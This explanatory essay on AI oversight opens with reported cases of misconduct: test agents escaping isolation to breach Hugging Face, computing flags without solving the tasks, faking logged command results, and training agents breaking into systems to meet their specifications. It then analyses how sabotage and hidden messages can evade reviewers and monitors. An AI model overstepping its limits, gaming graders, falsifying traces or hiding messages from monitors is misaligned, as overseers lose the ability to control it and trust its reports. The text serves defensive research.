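All of these omissions concern finished code, which an assessor can read before anyone runs it. An agent acts while it is still working on its answer, so it may do harm before there is an answer to check. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, agents built on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

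The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of vulnerable software and required it to output a secret string, called a flag, as proof that it had broken in. The agents worked on isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

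METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another through a shared internal service, although they were not supposed to be able to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran their own commands on dozens of the company's servers, obtained credentials and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

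The submitted flags alone would not have shown any of this. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the software. A flag calculated this way is identical to one obtained honestly, and OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. An agent that joined the attack and then submitted nothing would have looked like one that had tried the task and failed.

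The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected a stricter grader. ExploitGym's published description includes a second check of whether the agent used the intended weakness, but OpenAI had not implemented it. Agents that already had the right flag therefore kept looking for ways to get past a check that did not exist. The attack on Hugging Face could not have raised any agent's score, and METR concludes that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked.

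A correct flag for an impossible task might have led an assessor to suspect cheating. But it would have shown only that the agent had found another way to get the flag, not that it had attacked a different company.

The breach came to light by other means. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring detected unusual use of internal credentials, and the next day its staff connected the two events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff on duty traced it to agents using an improvised message board but let the test continue. Although the staff misjudged this evidence, someone who saw only the flags would have had no evidence at all.

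A monitor that reads an agent's *execution trace*, the full sequence of steps and actions behind an output, is much more likely to detect such behaviour. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which was not running on this test, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate may be too favourable.

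Traces can also be false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, in which an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. The fakes it noticed were small trials, and it could not rule out better-hidden ones. But OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two organisations may be describing different logs. METR's three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and did not verify OpenAI's own report.

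While looking for the origins of this behaviour, OpenAI found similar cases in the models' training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent had to publish a post that displayed a particular time, but the page had no option for setting the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both outputs met their specifications, and training rewarded both agents, which makes a model more likely to do the same again. Checking only outputs can therefore encourage harmful methods as well as miss them.

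OpenAI now plans to make more use of graders that also assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping or asking for help when the task is broken. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products cut the models' tendency to attack other systems during this test by a factor of more than 100, so written limits evidently help, although someone has to think of them in advance.

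### Penalising impact

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing forbidden changes one by one. Their proposal is to discourage an AI system from changing things in general, unless the task is worth it. The system then learns or plans with a modified reward:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The baseline is a state of the world used for comparison, the deviation measures how far the actual state differs from it, and the weight β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. If β is too small, the system will do damage whenever it is convenient, and if β is too large, the best plan is to do nothing.

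Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. It counts the states that the system could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach, or can reach only with more effort. Let R(a, s) be 1 if the system can get from state a to state s at once, smaller if it needs more steps, and 0 if it cannot get there at all. With N possible states in total, the deviation is

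(1/N) × the sum over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s), 0)

The program that deletes its input file shows how this works. For simplicity, let R be 1 for any state that the program can reach, however many steps it takes. Suppose the disk has 100 possible states and the file exists in 50 of them. Before the deletion, the program can reach all 100. Afterwards, if there is no other copy, it can reach only the 50 without the file, so the deviation is 50/100, or 0.5. Moving the file to another folder incurs no penalty, because the program can move it back. If deleting the file saves disk space worth 0.2 units of reward, a weight of 0.1 makes the penalty 0.05, so the program still gains by deleting the file. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.5 and the program keeps the file. Nobody had to write a frame condition about the file. But the measure treats all states as equally important,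 so it would penalise the loss of a worthless temporary file just as heavily if that made as many states unreachable.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, is based on goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of extra goals, which can even be random. For each goal, the system estimates how well it could achieve it after a proposed action and after doing nothing. The deviation is the sum of the absolute differences, adjusted for scale. In small simulated worlds, random goals were often enough to keep the system from doing irreversible damage. Because the differences are absolute, gains count as well as losses. Controlling another company's servers would help an agent achieve many goals, so this measure would penalise the takeover even if nothing had broken yet. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it would not penalise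 the takeover in that case.

Both methods need a baseline, and every obvious choice causes problems. The simplest is the state of the world when the system started, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the system. If a hospital system is penalised for every difference from this morning's records, it has a reason to stop doctors from entering new prescriptions.

Another possible baseline is the state the world would now be in if the system had never acted. The system is then no longer penalized for changes that doctors make, but it may be penalized for its own successes. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt is carrying a vase towards a drop, and the system earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken without the system, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the system can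 reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

To prevent this, both groups compare each action with doing nothing in the current situation. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the system gains nothing by breaking it. But the same rule removes a reason for the system to undo its own side effects. If it has opened a door and rain is coming in, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door. Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard either, since a car on a winding road can crash if the driver does nothing.

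The comparison also has to cover a long enough period. An update that removes a drug warning doesn't affect a patient until a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, which might be weeks later. A penalty that compares only the next moment would miss the harm. To include it, the system would have to predict what the hospital's staff will do over those weeks, with and without the update.

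## Deliberate flaws in work that passes review

A *deliberate flaw*, also called sabotage, is a defect that an author plants so that the output passes the check and still does harm. Even if the hospital's requirements have no gaps, an author who wants a software update to cause harm can break one of them where the reviewer is unlikely to look. Sabotage differs from choosing a harmful answer among flawless ones because a perfect reviewer could point to the defect.

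### Average mistakes and chosen mistakes

Suppose that 95 per cent of the mistakes programmers make by accident are of a familiar kind, such as a misplaced decimal point, and that the hospital's reviewers miss 1 per cent of these. The other 5 per cent are of an awkward kind, such as a dose calculation that goes wrong only when two nurses save a record at the same moment. The reviewers miss 60 per cent of those. For 10,000 accidental flaws, the numbers are:

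| Kind of flaw | Accidental flaws | Flaws the reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,500 | 95 |
| Awkward | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 395 |

The reviewers miss about 4 per cent of accidental mistakes, so the supplier can truthfully claim that they catch 96 per cent. But an author who plants only hard-to-spot flaws will get 60 per cent of them past the same reviewers, about 15 times the rate for accidental mistakes.

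In general, let p_i be the share of accidental flaws that are of kind i, and m_i the probability that reviewers miss a flaw of that kind. The two rates are:

- accidental flaws missed = p_1·m_1 + p_2·m_2 + … + p_n·m_n
- chosen flaws missed = the largest of m_1, m_2, …, m_n

The miss rate for accidental mistakes is an average over kinds of flaw, while the miss rate for deliberately chosen flaws is the maximum over those kinds. If a kind of flaw never happens by accident, its p_i is zero and it adds nothing to the average, even if reviewers would miss it every time. So a low miss rate on accidental mistakes, however much data supports it, puts no upper limit on the miss rate for chosen ones. Freivalds' test doesn't have this problem, because each round has at most a one-in-two chance of missing any given wrong matrix.

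The author needs to know only a little about what the reviewers overlook. Of the 395 flaws that got through, 300 were awkward. An author who copies a flaw that got through before will succeed about 46 per cent of the time, provided the reviewers have not learned from it.

Even rare sabotage can account for most of the flaws that remain after review. Suppose the author sabotages 100 of 10,000 updates, and a tenth of the other 9,900 contain an accidental flaw. The reviewers will miss 60 of the 100 deliberate flaws and about 39 of the 990 accidental ones.

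Extra reviewers help only if they overlook different things. If each reviewer independently misses a hard-to-spot flaw 60 per cent of the time, two will both miss it 36 per cent of the time, and it takes ten to reduce the chance that they all miss it to below 1 per cent. If the reviewers all trained together and use the same checklist, the tenth may add almost nothing.

If an author plants ten awkward flaws, reviewers will almost certainly catch at least one. That could expose the rest, but only if the hospital recognises the flaw as deliberate, and an awkward flaw looks like a mistake an honest programmer might make.

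### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth

AI safety researchers disagree about whether reviewers could cope with an author like this. Eliezer Yudkowsky put the pessimistic case in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The essay is a numbered list of reasons to expect that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) far more capable than people would kill everyone. Items 28 to 30 are about checking:

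- Item 28: the AGI is smarter than its checkers in whatever field it works in, so they cannot examine all the options it considers or foresee all the consequences of its outputs.
- Item 29: an output takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people cannot tell by inspecting it whether the consequences will be good.
- Item 30: a plan that people could not have made themselves must rely on something they don't know, so they cannot use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do.

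In item 30, Yudkowsky discusses a "pivotal act", an act powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He concludes that no plan for such an act is "humanly checkable". He adds that people could not vouch even for the plans of a hostile human as clever as themselves.

Item 28 proves little by itself, because a person can check a finished Sudoku without looking at the grids the solver rejected. Item 30 is a stronger argument, but it leaves a step unproved. People who could not have found a plan may still be able to check it once they see the new fact and the evidence for it, as a doctor who could not have invented a drug can read the results of its trial. Elsewhere in the list, Yudkowsky answers that trials don't help when the first serious failure kills everyone. That is a good answer for plans that nobody can safely test on a small scale, but he asserts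 without proof that every sufficiently powerful plan is like this.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation, replied that Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". When another reader asked for examples, he offered these:

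- A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. In machine learning, the reader may also need the code or an independent replication.
- A customer can verify that a programmer has done a good job more easily than write the software, given the chance to use it, a clear explanation and good tests.
- Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains what they observe far more easily than they could have invented it.
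- An engineer can run experiments on a new graphics chip or quantum computer without being able to build one.
- Even in philosophy or forecasting, judging a piece of work seems easier than producing it, especially if it comes with a convincing justification.

The examples are persuasive for work by honest authors. But in several of them the checker relies on the author's help, such as the programmer's explanation and tests or the philosopher's justification. A saboteur would write these to draw attention away from the flaw. Christiano's claim also only compares the work of checking with the work of writing. Checking a large program could take a tenth of the work of writing it and still be more work than a hospital can manage.

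John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, answered that in most fields expertise is no easier to verify than to acquire. He argued that most of the difficulty is in knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to, which takes expertise. Someone who knows nothing about hacking can see whether a particular hack works, but won't think to ask whether another programmer could read or safely modify the code. Another participant in a related discussion made a similar point about AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning which attacks a good cipher must withstand.

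Wentworth later applied the idea to his own house. If he picked an object at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed. For example, a desk and screen can put the neck at a slightly wrong angle, and the owner may not connect any resulting pain with the furniture. Critics replied that sitting in a chair is still much easier than making one, and that hidden defects in furniture don't refute a claim about which task is easier. Wentworth responded that a single property can be enough to cause disaster if people's survival depends on it and they cannot verify it.

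That response is sound, but it doesn't show that such a property would escape detection by a team of experts with time and instruments. In his household examples, the buyer barely looked. The manufacturers also had no wish to hurt anyone, so the examples provide little evidence about sabotage either way.

Other readers pressed Christiano on authors who set out to deceive. He accepted that someone could build useless computer hardware that looked useful, but thought this would be much harder than building useful hardware. He also thought that if someone else explained why the hardware was useless, recognising that the explanation was right would be much easier than designing the deception.

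This further reply leaves two steps unproved. Somebody has to find the explanation before anyone can recognise it. In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map. He was not trying to hide the mistake, and it was easy to confirm once Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method failed, but mathematicians had generally accepted the proof for eleven years by then.

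The other step is the assumption that a deceiver has to fake the usefulness of the whole product. A saboteur can build useful hardware and add one small defect. In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor, a hidden way in for attackers, in XZ Utils, a compression program found on many Linux computers. The program still compressed files properly. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to it for about two years and become one of its maintainers before adding the backdoor. Freund found it while investigating why logins had become about half a second slower, not while reviewing the program. Once he published his findings, other engineers could confirm them quickly, as Christiano would expect.

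Wentworth also argues by counting that, among all possible ten-page research proposals, far fewer look good and are good than merely look good, because each extra requirement rules out most of what remains. As an illustration, another participant supposed that 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of those are correct. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct. Christiano objected that the same argument would imply that nearly all persuasive work by people is bad, and that authors don't choose at random. He is right that the count alone doesn't show how likely a proposal is to be correct, since that depends on how the author arrives at it. But if the author chooses only for looks, the count explains why so many of the available proposals would be bad.

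Christiano concedes that in a short review, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work. He thinks the balance shifts quickly when the review is long and equally well-informed critics are looking for flaws. Wentworth doubts that better evaluation helps much until it is almost perfect, and the two agreed that this was a real disagreement.

### Planted errors in peer review

Researchers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, measured how much expert reviewers miss in ordinary conditions. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent reports commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and asking some to sign their reports did not improve the reviews. Richard Smith, the journal's editor at the time, reported in *Peer review*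 (1997) that nobody found more than five weaknesses and that 16 per cent found none.

A larger experiment tested whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly divided 607 of the journal's reviewers into three groups. One group was trained face to face, another took a self-taught course and the third had no training. During the study, the researchers sent all of them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper.

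Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29 and 33 per cent of the major errors in each. Training made little difference. Results varied between reviewers, and *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly 25 per cent found one error or fewer.

Journal reviewers usually work unpaid and with little time, and they may stop listing errors once they have found a reason to reject a paper. This could make them look worse at finding errors than they are. But stopping early cannot be the main reason reviewers missed errors in the 2008 experiment, because those who did not recommend rejection found fewer than those who did.

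Some errors were much easier to see than others. Reviewers most often noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. Over 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper pointed this out, compared with under 40 per cent of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially about errors in how a study relates to other people's work.

Such differences weaken a team of reviewers as well as a single one. If three independent reviewers each had a 29 per cent chance of spotting any given error, all three would miss it 36 per cent of the time. If instead each had a 50 per cent chance of spotting half the errors and an 8 per cent chance of spotting the other half, the average would still be 29 per cent, but all three would miss 45 per cent of the errors overall. They would miss 78 per cent of the harder half, and a saboteur would choose errors of that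 kind.

Neither experiment measured sabotage. The researchers planted errors to see what reviewers notice, and did not try to find the errors most likely to be missed. They also put many errors in each paper, whereas a saboteur might put one in an otherwise excellent paper. Only 16 per cent of reviewers missed all eight weaknesses in the 1998 paper, but a reviewer who finds two of the eight on average would miss a typical single weakness about three-quarters of the time.

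Retracted papers are closer to real deception, because journals retract some papers for fraud. In one sample, about half of the original reviews had recommended acceptance or minor changes, and few had recommended rejection. But all of these papers had passed review, so the sample cannot show how often dishonest papers pass.

Christiano can reasonably answer that reviewing a medical paper in an evening is very different from testing a chip for a month. The hospital's reviewer can also run the update, whereas a journal reviewer cannot rerun a clinical trial. But even Christiano thinks a short review is easy to fool, and a busy reviewer who reads an update once, sees that the tests passed and approves it is doing a short review.

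### Trust in the author

Review among people also works partly because most authors are honest. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes between evaluating an output and the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book or find out who wrote it and how, and most people do some of both. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, and how much of it the system's behaviour can provide is a separate problem. Without this evidence, reviewers have to catch more flaws by checking the output itself.

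Wentworth makes a related point about explanations. People find it harder to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion, so a colleague who explains every step gives some evidence of good faith. But an AI system whose reasoning is very unlike a person's might produce a readable explanation more easily than it could reason in the way the explanation describes.

Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful about handing safety research to AI systems. The systems would only need to match the best human researchers, so their reviewers would not have to outwit a superintelligence. He also expects reviewers to do much of the checking with experiments and formal proofs, and worries more about conceptual research, where the main test is whether people find an argument convincing after thinking about it. Most of this optimism applies to systems that are not working against their reviewers, and he treats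 deliberate sabotage as a further and very serious problem.

### AI critics and debate

If the difficulty is finding the flaw rather than recognising it, another AI system could find it. Jan Leike, who has led safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues for this in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says people are not good at finding every bug in a program, but they can judge a suspected bug much more easily when a model shows them the line and an input that triggers it. Leike has also pointed out that reviewers can reject some good work, because AI systems can easily produce more, but must not accept bad work.

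In Saldivar and Slivinski's test with planted errors, the ordinary AI judge missed about 17 per cent of the errors overall. An author who knew that this judge was weak on hidden assumptions could plant only errors of that kind and expect about 38 per cent to get through, or about 9 per cent against the step-by-step judges. These judges did far better than the medical reviewers, though on very different material. The figure for hidden assumptions is not an upper limit, since an author could look for a kind of error that the test did not include.

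An AI system that can run a copy of the critic can test drafts against it and submit only one that raises no alarm. It may not even need to do this if the critic is a version of the same model, because the two are likely to overlook the same things. A critic that raises too many false alarms may also lead reviewers to dismiss a real one without reading it.

Yudkowsky adds in item 35 that a critic might side with the author. He argues that two sufficiently advanced systems with different goals could reason about each other's code and agree to share the gains if the critic lets a harmful design through. His example excludes systems of about human intelligence, so it does not count against critics a hospital could use today. It matters more for plans to keep using the same arrangement as the systems improve.

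In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges, both people and weaker models, answered correctly much more often after a debate than without one. The debaters could support their claims with verified quotations, which made lies easier to expose than in most research or software.

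Debate has a known weakness that resembles the problem with Kempe's proof. A dishonest debater can split a false argument into a very large number of plausible steps. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the faulty step, so the judge never gets a specific objection to assess. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate in which one system breaks the argument into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without using much more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. It is doubtful that a dosing program would meet this condition, since one wrong character can change the dose.

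At ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference, organisers also tested AI assistance in ordinary peer review. In a randomised experiment, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts and pointed out remarks that were vague or seemed mistaken. About a quarter of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. The revised reviews were more specific, but the organisers did not plant errors in the papers, so the experiment could not show whether reviewers caught more errors.

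To test its review against sabotage, the hospital could pay skilled programmers to study how its reviewers and AI critics work, and then slip harmless but forbidden changes into otherwise good updates. The share that got through would be a much better guide to how well the review catches sabotage than the 96 per cent catch rate for accidental mistakes. The test would still cover only flaws that those programmers could think of, and an AI system that writes better code than they do may find others.

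## Harmful choices and hidden messages among valid answers

An output can also do harm even if it has no defect that a better reviewer could find. When a specification allows many valid answers, an AI system with another purpose can pick the answer that best serves that purpose, or use its choice to send a message to someone who knows how to read it.

### How much a choice can carry

Suppose the specification for each update to the pharmacy software leaves 40 decisions open, with two acceptable options for each. For example, the program might look up the patient's weight before or after their age. If the decisions don't affect one another, each update has 2^40 valid versions, or about 1.1 trillion.

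With N valid answers, the author's choice can carry up to log2 N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose the author and a recipient have agreed which answer stands for which message. Each message needs its own answer, so there cannot be more messages than valid answers. There are 2^k possible messages of k bits, so 2^k can be at most N, and k can be at most log2 N. Each of the hospital's updates can therefore carry up to 40 bits. Together, 3,000 updates can carry up to 120,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes, which is enough for about 2,500 words of plain English, and every update would still pass.

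The figure is an upper limit, because an author who always makes the same decisions sends nothing, and some decisions that look free affect speed or readability. By contrast, a program that reports the two prime factors of a number can choose only which factor to print first. The order can carry one bit, and the specification can remove it by requiring the smaller factor first.

A harmful choice needs little freedom. If one valid version in 1,000 serves the author's other purpose, an author who picks at random will deliver one about once in 1,000 updates. An author who looks for such a version can deliver one every time, using only about 10 of the 40 bits, since log2 1,000 is about 10. If half of the valid versions serve the purpose, one bit is enough.

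### Harm without a defect

In the early 1980s, many US travel agents booked flights through Sabre, a computer system owned by American Airlines. Sabre listed American's flights ahead of rivals' flights that suited the customer better. The flights existed and the times were right, but agents mostly booked from the first screen, so the order brought American extra business. US regulators banned the practice in 1984.

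The pharmacy software could do the same with drugs. Suppose the hospital requires a screen that shows all eight equivalent painkillers but doesn't specify the order. All 40,320 possible orders meet the requirement. If busy doctors tend to choose the first drug on the list, an author can use the order to favour one manufacturer, or the drug that patients most easily become dependent on. A reviewer who compares the screen with the specification will correctly find that it complies.

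A series of updates may reveal what the author is doing. If the eight drugs come from eight manufacturers and the order is random, a given manufacturer has a one in eight chance of being first on any one list, and about a one in a billion chance of being first on ten separate lists. But the reviewer has to think of comparing the lists, and has to suspect the order rather than something else the author was free to decide.

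Once somebody notices the problem, the hospital can require alphabetical order. That removes the author's choice in this one case.

### Specifications with one valid answer

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In many schemes, the signer uses a fresh random number each time, so the same message has an enormous number of valid signatures. A dishonest signing device could choose among them to leak information, including the secret key. A *unique signature* scheme removes this choice by allowing exactly one valid signature for each message and public key.

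A toy version of RSA, a well-known signature method, shows how this is possible. The public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3. A fixed rule turns the message into a number below 33, say 5. A valid signature is a whole number from 0 to 32 whose cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Only 14 qualifies, because 14 × 14 × 14 = 2,744, which is 83 × 33 + 5. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the signature directly. Real keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, which no one but the key's owner is known to be able to factor.

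With one valid answer, log2 N is zero, so the signature carries nothing that the recipient couldn't work out from the message and the public key. The signer still has a little freedom, because it can refuse to sign or delay signing. The checker also has to verify that the public key was properly made, because uniqueness depends on it.

Programmers can partly limit hidden messages with ordinary software. Many teams already run an automatic formatter, which rewrites all code in one standard layout. If a formatter settled 25 of the 40 open decisions, leaving 15, the capacity of 3,000 updates would fall from 15 kilobytes to less than 6. A trusted program could also make some of the remaining decisions at random after the author has finished, which would scramble any message in them.

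Settling every decision is much harder, because someone would have to specify each step of the program, which is almost the same as writing the update. Even if only one answer is valid, it can still be harmful. If the specification contains a wrong dose, every valid update will contain it too.

### Sampling instead of optimising

A second remedy keeps the many valid answers but stops the system from searching them for the best one. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a *quantilizer* for this purpose. It starts from a base distribution, which assigns each possible answer a probability, such as the probability that a careful human programmer would write it. The quantilizer ranks the answers by a score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, such as 1 per cent, and picks from these at random.

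Ordinary optimisation always takes the answer with the highest score, however strange. If the score omits something important, the highest-scoring answer may sacrifice it to score well. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that lowers cancer rates by increasing deaths from another disease. People almost never propose this, so the base distribution gives it a very low probability, and a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it.

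Taylor proved a limit on the expected harm. Let D(a) be the base probability of answer a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer discards all but a share q of the probability and scales up the rest by 1/q so that it adds up to 1 again. No answer can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

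Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all answers gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose that one in 100,000 updates from the trusted programmers is harmful. With q = 1 per cent, the bound is 100 times that, or 1 in 1,000. For example, if there are 100,000 equally likely updates and one is harmful, the quantilizer keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and picks one of those at random. At worst, the harmful update is among them and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked. An optimiser would pick it every time if it had the highest score.

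The proof assumes that harm is never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without this assumption. He divided an answer's true value into the score and everything the score leaves out. If the omitted part can be very bad but only moderately good, no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization. If it can be both very bad and very good, the guarantee disappears, because terrible and wonderful answers may cancel out in the base distribution, making it look safe on average, while the quantilizer keeps only the terrible ones.

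Carey also tried the method in three computer games where a simple score differed from the real aim. In a pinball game, for instance, players can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, which Carey counted as unwanted. Programs trained only to maximise the score did badly on the real aim in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on recorded games, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

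In 2024, Fischer proposed a related method in which users accept only answers from a random subset of the possible answers, so an untrusted system has fewer to choose from.

### When ordinary answers are not safe

The bound applies to a single choice, but the hospital installs thousands of updates. If each update carried the maximum risk of 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 updates would include three harmful ones on average. If the risks were also independent, the chance of at least one harmful update would be about 95 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the trusted programmers. MIRI reports that Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated situations.

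Hard tasks weaken the bound further. If only one ordinary attempt in a million would succeed, q has to be about one in a million for the quantilizer to have a good chance of success. The bound is then a million times the base rate. For a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that gives a bound of 10, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. Sampling therefore offers the least protection on tasks that nobody can yet do, which are the ones people most want an advanced system for.

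The hospital also needs a base distribution it can trust. It cannot ask its programmers for 100,000 versions of each update. A model that imitates them would be cheaper, but its mistakes could raise the base rate of harm. Using the untrusted system to supply the base distribution would defeat the purpose. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought called training a quantilizer an open problem.

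All of this assumes that ordinary valid answers are usually safe, but in computer security they often aren't. In January 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of databases running on the popular program MongoDB and demanded money for the data. The owners had left the databases open to the internet without a password. The databases worked, and nobody had planned to make them vulnerable. There are many more ways to build a working system with a security flaw than without one.

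If 30 per cent of ordinary updates leave such a hole, a system that imitates ordinary programmers perfectly will leave one in 30 per cent of its updates. For q = 1 per cent, the bound would be 100 times as high, which would allow a hole in every update.

Supporters of sampling can reply that it removes the hardest part of the problem, an intelligent author who selects answers for a harmful purpose, and that accidental security holes are a separate problem that security engineers already know how to look for. This is a fair defence for tasks where dangerous answers are rare. But where they are common, a slight bias does a lot of damage. For example, two database programs may be equally respectable, though owners of one more often forget to set a password. An author who always picks that one has used only a single bit, the choice between two options, and can give honest reasons for it.

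### The prisoners' problem

A *hidden message* is information that only an informed recipient can read in an ordinary-looking output. Hiding information this way is called steganography. It differs from encryption, which makes a message unreadable but does not conceal that it exists.

In 1983, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, described the situation as a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read every one, and an encrypted letter would immediately make him suspicious. The prisoners therefore have to hide the plan in letters about ordinary matters. In the hospital's case, the reviewer is the warden and the updates are the letters.

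Simmons had encountered the problem in arms control. In the late 1970s, the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count the American missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side would accept the readings only if they carried signatures that the Americans could not forge. Simmons realised that such signatures could also carry hidden information. Ten bits could identify any one silo, because 2^10 is 1,024.

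The computer scientist Christian Cachin gave a standard definition of how well a message is hidden in 1998. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary author writes text x, and S(x) the probability that someone who is hiding a message writes it. Cachin measured the difference by the relative entropy:

the sum over all texts x of P(x) × log2(P(x)/S(x))

This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two probabilities are the same for every text. In that case, no detector can do better than guessing. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 5 per cent of ordinary texts. Because texts with hidden messages have the same probabilities, it also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of them. If half of all texts contain a message, the detector is right about 5 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the others, which averages 50 per cent. The average is 50 per cent for any other alarm rate too, and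 a more powerful computer doesn't help.

A careless sender is easier to catch. Suppose that ordinary programmers choose the first option in 90 per cent of the 40 open decisions, and that a sender's messages make both options equally common. The relative entropy is

0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits for each decision

An ordinary update would contain the first option about 36 times and the sender's update would contain it about 20 times, so a reviewer who knew the usual frequency could catch almost all of the sender's updates by counting.

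The relative entropy falls to zero only if the sender also uses the first option 90 per cent of the time. A choice with such uneven odds carries at most 0.47 bits instead of 1, so the capacity of each update falls from 40 bits to about 19, and that of all 3,000 updates from 15 kilobytes to about 7. In this example, staying hidden reduces the sender's capacity by about half, which still leaves room for a long message.

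### Measuring hidden messages by their effects

A warden can use Cachin's definition only if the warden knows what ordinary letters look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that nobody knows what ordinary written reasoning from AI models looks like. To collect ordinary examples, a researcher would first have to identify the ones without hidden messages, which is the original problem. Models also differ so much that examples from one may be a poor guide to another. Odd wording can be a harmless result of training, and text with a hidden message can look normal.

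Their alternative is to look at what the text enables its reader to do. They compare two readers of similar ability. The receiver may know how to read a hidden message, while the sentinel is trusted and does not. Each attempts a task with the text and without it. The *steganographic gap* is

(receiver's gain from the text) − (sentinel's gain from the text)

Suppose both readers solve 40 per cent of some hard problems without the text. With it, the receiver solves 90 per cent and the sentinel 50 per cent. The gains are 50 and 10 points, so the gap is 40 points, or four-fifths of the receiver's gain. Under this definition, a text is steganographic if the gap is positive. In tests where the researchers had hidden the messages themselves, the gap changed systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor.

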